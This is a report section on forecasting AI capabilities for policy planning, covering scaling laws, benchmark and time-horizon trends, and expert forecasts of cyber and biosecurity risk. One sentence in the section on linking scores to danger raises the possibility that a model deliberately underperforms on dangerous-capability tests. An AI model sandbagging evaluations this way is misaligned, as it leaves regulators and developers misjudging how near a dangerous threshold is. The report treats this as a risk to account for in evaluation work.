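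Lourie and colleagues build on this finding in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments. They argue that if the pre-training data are fixed, two models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities. They compared two ways of arranging a model's layers and found that scores on several easy benchmarks depended on the loss and hardly at all on the arrangement.

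This would help a regulator judge a new architecture that reaches an old model's loss with a third of the compute, because the two models should have similar abilities. It helps less with a frontier run, which usually aims for a loss that no earlier model has reached. The loss forecast also becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the small runs. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to independent sets of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mostly because the estimates of irreducible loss varied so much.

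### Detecting an ability early

Snell and colleagues tried to predict an emergent ability while every available model was still at the level of guessing. Their method uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to improve on the task at a higher pre-training loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. In effect, fine-tuning brings the jump forward to weaker models, and more examples bring it further forward. The researchers fit this shift with a formula:

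E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the pre-training loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted the constants. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

They back-tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They used saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model to predict when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would improve. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the best-trained copies to see how early the method could still predict the improvement. The last column of the table converts their results into time, assuming that the compute used in a developer's largest training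 run quadruples every year.

| Benchmark | Compute needed for the jump, relative to the models used | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A year's notice would be enough to build misuse filters, but not to prepare a public agency that needs 18 months. Snell and colleagues note that their results extrapolate much less far than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score, which extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. At the same growth rate, that factor would give about five years' notice, but OpenAI's forecast covered problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

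The method was also applied to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero. The estimate was that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, since the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a limited set of examples often does little to improve a model's general ability. To forecast whether a model will be able to help with a weapon, a developer would also have to train smaller models to do so, and then protect them from theft.

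### What goes into the training data

Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training text to limit misuse. The model scores 80% on a hacking test but would have scored 90% with the material left in. Its predecessor scored 35% (the figures are invented).

A forecast that assumed the cyberattack material would stay in the training data would be 10 percentage points too high, and the model would fail 20% of tasks, twice the 10% forecast. A forecast that a model trained without the material would stay near its predecessor's 35% would make a much larger error, 45 points too low. Such a model could still get better at hacking because it had improved at programming and reasoning in general. Removing material might have a larger effect on an ability that depends more on specialised facts, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses.

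Loss would probably not reveal that material on cyberattacks had been left out of the training text, because such material is presumably a tiny part of the text and omitting it would barely alter the average. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own approach: once the data change, loss is no longer a proxy for capability, and small experiments become much less useful for predicting what a large model will do.

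A developer can partly get around this by training two sets of small models, one with the disputed material and one without, and extrapolating from both. That works if the small models can already do some of the tasks. If both sets score zero, fine-tuning them may still reveal a difference. The first and second versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text, and the second began to improve on MMLU earlier. Snell and colleagues correctly predicted which version would improve first using only the 3-billion-parameter models.

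The forecast also has to specify who will use the model. If the developer makes the weights public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train a copy on the material missing from the original training data. The developer's forecast could then be right about the released model but understate what an attacker's copy can do a month later.

### Reinforcement learning

To predict what reinforcement learning adds to a pre-trained model, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) looking for a suitable curve. They settled on this one:

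R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the share of problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share it solved before.
- A is the ceiling, the share it would solve with unlimited reinforcement learning.
- M is the number of GPU-hours that produces half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

Training recipes have different ceilings, so the recipe that looks best in a short experiment can do worse than another in a long run. The table applies the formula to two invented recipes that start from the same model. The model solves 30% of the problems before reinforcement learning, and B is 1 for both recipes.

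| GPU-hours | Fast recipe (ceiling 50%, M = 1,000) | Slow recipe (ceiling 60%, M = 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 36% |
| 4,000 | 46% | 45% |
| 16,000 | 49% | 54% |
| 64,000 | 50% | 58% |

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the model's results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 45,000. These forecasts are good, but they extend to only two or three times the GPU-hours used for fitting, and they cover only problems from the same collection as the training problems. Some of the training recipes became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a curve fitted to a short run would not have predicted.

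Minor engineering choices can also change the performance ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A developer who made that change after forecasting could end up with a much more capable model than predicted, using almost the same compute.

These forecasts also come late, because the formula applies to one model and set of training data, and the developer can't fit it until that model has been pre-trained. In the invented calendar used earlier, post-training runs from month 7 to month 10. A forecast based on the first half of post-training would be ready in the middle of month 8, more than two months after work on misuse filters had to begin. Developers could fit curves to an older model instead, but they would then have to predict how the ceiling changes with a better starting model.

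Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also fitted curves to reinforcement learning runs. The curves predicted performance later in training more accurately for some mixtures of training problems and some test topics than for others. They also trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Such side effects make dangerous abilities harder to forecast, because a developer may track only the skills it is training.

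Pre-training compute is a poor guide to the effects of later reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two generations of reasoning models, o1 and o3. If a developer started at DeepSeek's share and multiplied reinforcement learning by ten, total training compute would rise by only about a third. That increase is close to the 30% error the European Commission allows in a compute estimate, but the added reinforcement learning could greatly change what the model can do.

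Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw this as a threat to laws built around compute thresholds. Regulators had been able to predict roughly what a new model would do because progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, which only a few companies could afford. When Caputo wrote in January 2025, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Developers have not given up on pre-training since then, but the argument holds as long as a growing part of a model's ability comes from other sources. The Commission's later guidelines partly address the concern by counting post-training compute, but the combined total does not show how much of each kind a developer used.

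### Inference compute

Users can also get more out of a finished model by spending more inference compute, for example by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. If a model's chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt is q, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time looks harmless in a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Forecasts based on training compute can't account for this increase, because users choose how many attempts to make after the model's release.

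A forecaster also can't put an average score into the formula. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues found that the Qwen model solved 3.8% of problems on the first attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. If the model had had a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. It must have had almost no chance on most problems and a fair chance on a few. To predict the effect of extra attempts, a developer needs the success rate on each problem, including rates too low to show up in an ordinary test.

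Reinforcement learning complicates the forecast further because it can affect first attempts and repeated attempts differently. On BoxNet it raised the first-attempt score to 9.9% and the repeated-attempt score to 51%. In mathematics it mostly improved the first-attempt score but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. A developer who forecast only the first-attempt score would see progress in both cases and miss that, in the second, an attacker with a large budget might have been better off with the earlier model.

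The number of attempts a forecast should assume depends on the threat. Someone attacking software can often run an attempt in minutes, see at once whether it worked and try again, so forecasting the model's success over 1,000 attempts may be realistic. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might need weeks and expensive materials for each attempt, so one or two is a fairer assumption. As computation gets cheaper, software attackers will be able to afford more attempts, and a forecast that was right on the day of release will become too low even if nobody retrains the model.

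## Trends across released models

The observational method uses released models' scores on public tests, which anyone can look up, whereas only a developer can train a ladder of small models. A forecaster fits a curve to the scores against training compute or release date and extends it to later models. The scores reflect gains from post-training and better tools, which forecasts from small runs mostly leave out. But the models come from different developers with different training recipes, so the forecaster has to assume that the whole industry will keep improving at its recent pace. That pace increased on one well-known measure, the length of task an AI agent can complete, and forecasts that assumed the old pace were far too low.

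### Early observational studies

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) relates training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Owen could predict the average score but not the scores on individual tasks. This is a problem for regulators because their capability thresholds mostly concern individual skills.

In the same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They tabulated many models' scores on many benchmarks and looked for the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. That combination alone accounted for about 80% of the variation, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Researchers often treat this combination, called the general factor below, as a measure of general capability.

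A forecaster can predict a model's general factor from its compute, and its score on a particular benchmark from its general factor. The prediction from compute works only within a family of similar models, and forecasters have to test a new family on several benchmarks before they can place it on the scale. A forecast based on one family's compute also leaves out the better methods that later families will use, so it tends to be too low.

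### Six ways to forecast the best model

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six versions of the method. They wanted to predict the frontier, the best score any model had reached by a given date or with a given amount of compute.

Each version starts from either training compute or release date. Two versions go directly to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

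Here x is the date or the logarithm of the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to past models. The other four versions first fit a straight line from x to a measure of general capability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score. The measure is either the general factor or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

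The researchers back-tested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, which included advanced mathematics and graduate-level science. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models in percentage points. This measure of typical error counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

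| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through general factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step routes. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because release date reflects both larger training runs and better methods, while compute reflects only the first. Their compute figures also left out post-training. In the direct route, compute predicted slightly better, but a difference of 0.6 points means little with so few frontier models.

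Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the back-test is weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, which are the ones planners need.

Release date also predicts scores well only at the frontier. Across all the models, it was the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points, against 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for the general factor. This is unsurprising, since developers release small, cheap models in the same month as large ones. Release dates can therefore help a public agency estimate when some model will reach a given score, but they are little help to a regulator who has just received a developer's notification and wants to know what that model will do.

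### The same model with better tools

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, would score on three tests. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real bugs in software projects. Cybench consists of cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench consists of research engineering problems in machine learning. The researchers predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then test scores from Elo ratings, because companies no longer publish the compute used for most frontier models, while nearly all of those models have an Elo rating.

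They ran 17 models on the first two tests with simple tools (two ways to run commands and a file editor) and a limit of 50 messages per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems. The best public set-up known to use the same model solved 62.2%, with tools and instructions designed for this kind of task. Such set-ups often also use more inference compute.

Because of this gap, the researchers made two forecasts. They expected the best public set-ups to reach 90% on SWE-bench around March 2026, and simple tools to reach it in January 2028. The assumption about tools therefore moved the date by 22 months, which is longer than the public agency in the invented calendar needs to prepare.

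On Cybench the two dates were only six months apart, December 2026 and June 2027. The researchers think this is because people had put far less work into improving the models' Cybench results. A small gap on a test of dangerous capability may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tried hard to get good results from the models.

### How the January 2026 forecasts turned out

The forecasts for January 2026 can now be compared with scores published in the preceding months.

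| Test and set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple tools | 54% | About 74% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified, best set-up | 87% | About 81% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Cybench, simple tools | 55% | No close match |
| Cybench, best set-up | 66% | About 77% in ten attempts (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | No close match |

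Anthropic reported the 81% figure in November 2025 and the Cybench score in September. The 74% figure comes from SWE-bench's maintainers, who also test models with one minimal set of tools.

The forecast for the best SWE-bench set-up was about six points too high, within the typical error of the back-test. It was also close in August 2025. An S-shaped curve through 87% in January 2026 and 90% in March would have been at about 76% in that earlier month. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, put the best score in August at 75%, well below the 85% that the AI 2027 scenario had expected.

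The forecast for models using simple tools was 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might progress faster than forecast, because they had fitted nearly all their curves to earlier models. They had also predicted a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate tools, but the actual gap was about seven. Later models could probably do for themselves much of what the elaborate tools had done for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

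On Cybench, the test closest to a danger that regulators worry about, even the higher forecast was too low. The comparison favors the model, which had ten attempts at each exercise and needed to succeed only once, though someone attacking real software can usually try more than once too.

The RE-Bench forecast is harder to score because METR has since merged the benchmark's tasks into a larger set. The forecast was that agents would match the human expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. A range that wide was reasonable for a forecast based on eight models, but it was of little use for planning because it was consistent with almost any decision about when to start preparing.

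Contamination could distort the SWE-bench comparison. The problems come from public software projects whose fixes are also public, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training, which would raise its score without a matching gain in skill. Scores near the top of a test are also less informative. The S-shaped curve assumes that 100% is reachable, but a few faulty problems are enough to keep scores below that.

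### Measuring models by the length of the task

Percentage scores on tests can't rise above 100, and a model that scores 80% on an easy test may be less capable than one that scores 40% on a hard test. METR instead measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and agents usually finish several times faster.

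According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works like this:

1. Experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one expert who needs an hour and another who needs four give a task length of two hours.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
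3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, T is the task length, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, P is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, which corresponds to a k of about 0.8. For someone who needs a reliable agent, the relevant horizon is therefore much shorter than the widely reported 50% horizon.

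Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had been growing exponentially since 2019:

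h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. METR estimated d at about seven months and found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date). METR also noted that progress might have been faster in 2024, but it had only a handful of models to judge by.

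### How the time-horizon trend has held up

The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025, and compares later models with projections based on two doubling times.

| Model | Date | Predicted, 7 months | Predicted, 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 1 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 32 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 21 min | 2 h 17 min |
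| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h 2 min | 3 h 58 min | About 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 h 44 min | 6 h 40 min | About 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 6 h 40 min | 32 h | About a work week |

The last measurement comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a report on METR's November update. If a work week is 40 hours, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of six after 21 months. METR changed its set of tasks during that period, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the change is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

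The error would have mattered for a safeguard tied to a time horizon of eight hours, where METR's template for developers sets its hacking threshold. Starting from 50 minutes, the trend with a seven-month doubling time reaches eight hours in January 2027, and the trend with a four-month doubling time reaches it in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. METR's main tasks aren't all hacking tasks, so this doesn't show that the model crossed the hacking threshold, but a developer who had planned security around the seven-month trend would have been eleven months late.

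The doubling time has been shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Faisal gives about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for recent models. Fitting the whole record since 2019 uses more data but assumes a constant pace. Fitting only the last year picks up a change of pace sooner, but a single unusual model can shift the result.

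Planning for a range is safer than planning for a single curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a January 2026 forecast of the longest horizon at the end of that year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecaster raised the median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and the November figure of a work week is at the top of the range. A planner would have needed to prepare for the 80th percentile, not just the median, to be ready.

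Some evidence suggests the doubling time will fall further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied AI research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities had been advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing part of the research. If that is right, any fixed doubling time will turn out too long. Other forecasters had expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and could no longer grow so fast. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but their argument still applies to 2027.

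### One extrapolation with two doubling times

Suppose a public agency wants to be ready before AI agents can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Rearranging METR's formula gives the waiting time:

t = d × log₂(H / h₀)

H is the target and h₀ is the current horizon of 40 hours. The target is 50 times as long, which is 5.6 doublings.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
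|---|---|---|
| Horizon in November 2027 | About 400 hours | About 130 hours |
| Horizon reaches 2,000 hours | July 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Latest start for an agency that needs 18 months | January 2027 | Autumn 2028 |

The agency has to start preparing next month if the faster trend continues, but it can wait until the autumn of 2028 if the slower one does. The recent record favours the faster trend. The agency could also apply the earlier rule for deciding whether to prepare, under which even a modest probability of the faster trend may justify starting now.

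An error in today's horizon affects the forecast less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Counting experts' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a larger systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by a little over four months.

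The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes METR's account of past progress more credible, but it doesn't show that the pace will continue. ErnestScribbler also points out that the doubling time could be wrong if stronger experts attempted the harder tasks, a bias that nobody outside METR can check.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal proportional increases in time horizon represent equal progress. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models may have seemed to improve unusually fast while their horizons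 were in the flat range, but the best models had passed it by early 2025, so the flat range can't explain the rapid growth since then.

### Running out of tasks

METR can measure a horizon well only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. Most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in early 2026 but wrote in a February progress report that even the larger set was "now nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). In May it warned on its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

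In June, METR (2026) ran a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, but relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. A trend is less useful as a check on developers when its newest point depends on information that a developer chooses to share.

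By November METR had added tasks that take people far longer, which let it estimate GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week. Few experts will spend weeks on a task just to provide a comparison for an AI, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

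The public record also has gaps. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, and for a time it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The chart also covers only public models, and companies' internal models may already be ahead of its trend.

### The Remote Labor Index

Scores on tests that resemble paid work can rise as fast as scores on more artificial tests. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

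The first results gave a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate, since every score was close to zero. One option was to borrow the pace of an older test. On an S-shaped curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by the same factor every month. For SWE-bench, the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues implied a factor of about 1.16. Applying that to the index gives:

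Starting odds: 0.025 / 0.975 ≈ 0.026

After 13 months: 0.026 × 1.16^13 ≈ 0.18, or a score of about 15%

The actual score was almost three times the forecast, because the odds grew by about 1.29 a month. The size of the error also depends heavily on which model is the latest. Anthropic's comparison puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, so a forecaster who checked the borrowed trend just before Fable 5.2 came out would have found its prediction only moderately low.

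GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person a week, but it finishes only a fifth of freelance projects to a professional standard. The freelance projects cover other kinds of work, and a client judges each one as a whole, while the software tasks, which are METR's main ones, have clear instructions and a program that checks the answer.

### From a score to a danger

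A planner who reads METR's chart as a forecast of ordinary work will expect too much of current models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to estimate the chart-based horizons from the models' scores on another index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. A gap that large would still be hard to explain by measurement error alone.

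Smaller tests with human judges support Naam. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own use, and its staff found none of the results good enough. The best model was "borderline above the bar", though, and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Work that needs judgement may be following a similar trend with a delay, but METR has too few such tasks to estimate its length.

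How far a dangerous capability lags behind test performance depends on how closely the harmful task resembles the test. Breaking into a computer system is fairly similar to METR's tasks. Guiding a novice through laboratory work is much messier, because the model has to deal with vague descriptions and faulty equipment. A model with a given time horizon could therefore pose a serious threat in cybersecurity but a limited one in biology.

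Barnett and Thiergart explain why no formula can convert a test score into a prediction of how a model will perform against real targets. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test correctly, testers can expect about 60% on similar questions from the same source. Real targets do not come from that source, so a model might do worse on them, or an attacker might find an approach the testers never tried and do much better. A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities might also underperform on purpose, which would pull the whole trend down and make a threshold look further away than it is.

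A regulator can narrow the gap between benchmark scores and real danger by running a few expensive, realistic trials and checking which scores go with success in them. For example, it could have professional testers attack well-defended practice networks using several generations of models. If only models with a hacking horizon above ten hours (an invented figure) made a large difference, the public trend in that horizon would give a rough date for the danger. The regulator would have to repeat the trials as models and defences changed. Nobody can safely run the most realistic trial for biological weapons.

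## Expert surveys, company estimates and AI forecasters

Some of the questions regulators care about have no trend to extrapolate. For example, nobody has run a series of realistic bioweapon trials, so forecasts of when AI could guide a novice through making a weapon have to rely on people's judgement. Enough forecasts of this kind can now be checked against results to give an idea of their quality. Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they overestimated how well it would do in the laboratory.

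### Asking and scoring

A forecasting question needs a precise event, a date and an agreed way to settle the answer. "When will AI be dangerous in biology?" lacks all three, so a forecaster might instead ask, "Will an AI model outscore the best of five teams of virologists on this test by the end of 2030?" People can still argue about whether the test matters.

Forecasters give a probability, or several percentiles if the answer is a number. Researchers usually score probabilities with the Brier score:

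Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and biosecurity, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. So far 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what AI went on to achieve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting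 tournament?*

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these figures give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, but they too gave each of these results less than a 50% chance.

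Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. The choice of questions favoured the simple rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a regulator who commissions a panel should compare the panel's answer with a fitted trend and ask for an explanation if they differ.

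The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their underestimates of AI progress don't come from a general habit of underrating new technology.

### Virologists and novices

The institute later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

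The study also included conditional forecasts, which estimate a risk if something else happens first. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, they put it at 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. A public agency could have used these estimates to choose its safeguards, but it would have been about five years late if it had also relied on the experts' dates.

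Later in 2025 forecasters made the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus from cells. It randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three tasks. The table comes from Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

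| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that the models helped novices to complete all three tasks, though they may have helped with individual ones. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their routine tasks are for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain. The trial tested models from the summer of 2025, so it provides little evidence of what current ones could do for a novice. When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, their median forecast was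 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. By the time of the laboratory trial, o3 had met the condition under which the earlier experts expected the annual risk of an epidemic to rise to 1.5%. Yet the 77 forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline, and lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the results. The studies surveyed different people and used slightly different definitions, but it seems many forecasters either hadn't noticed that AI had matched the virologists or no longer thought it mattered so much. If a regulator had required new safeguards because of the 1.5% figure, developers could soon have cited a panel that put the risk far lower.

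### Regular panels and surveys

The institute also runs LEAP, a continuing panel that forecasts AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, checked several of its forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to reach 32% by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel made. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

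Todd attributes the misses partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial, although it is about as large a step along the usual curve as one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters missed by far more on mathematical research. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the solution by late October.

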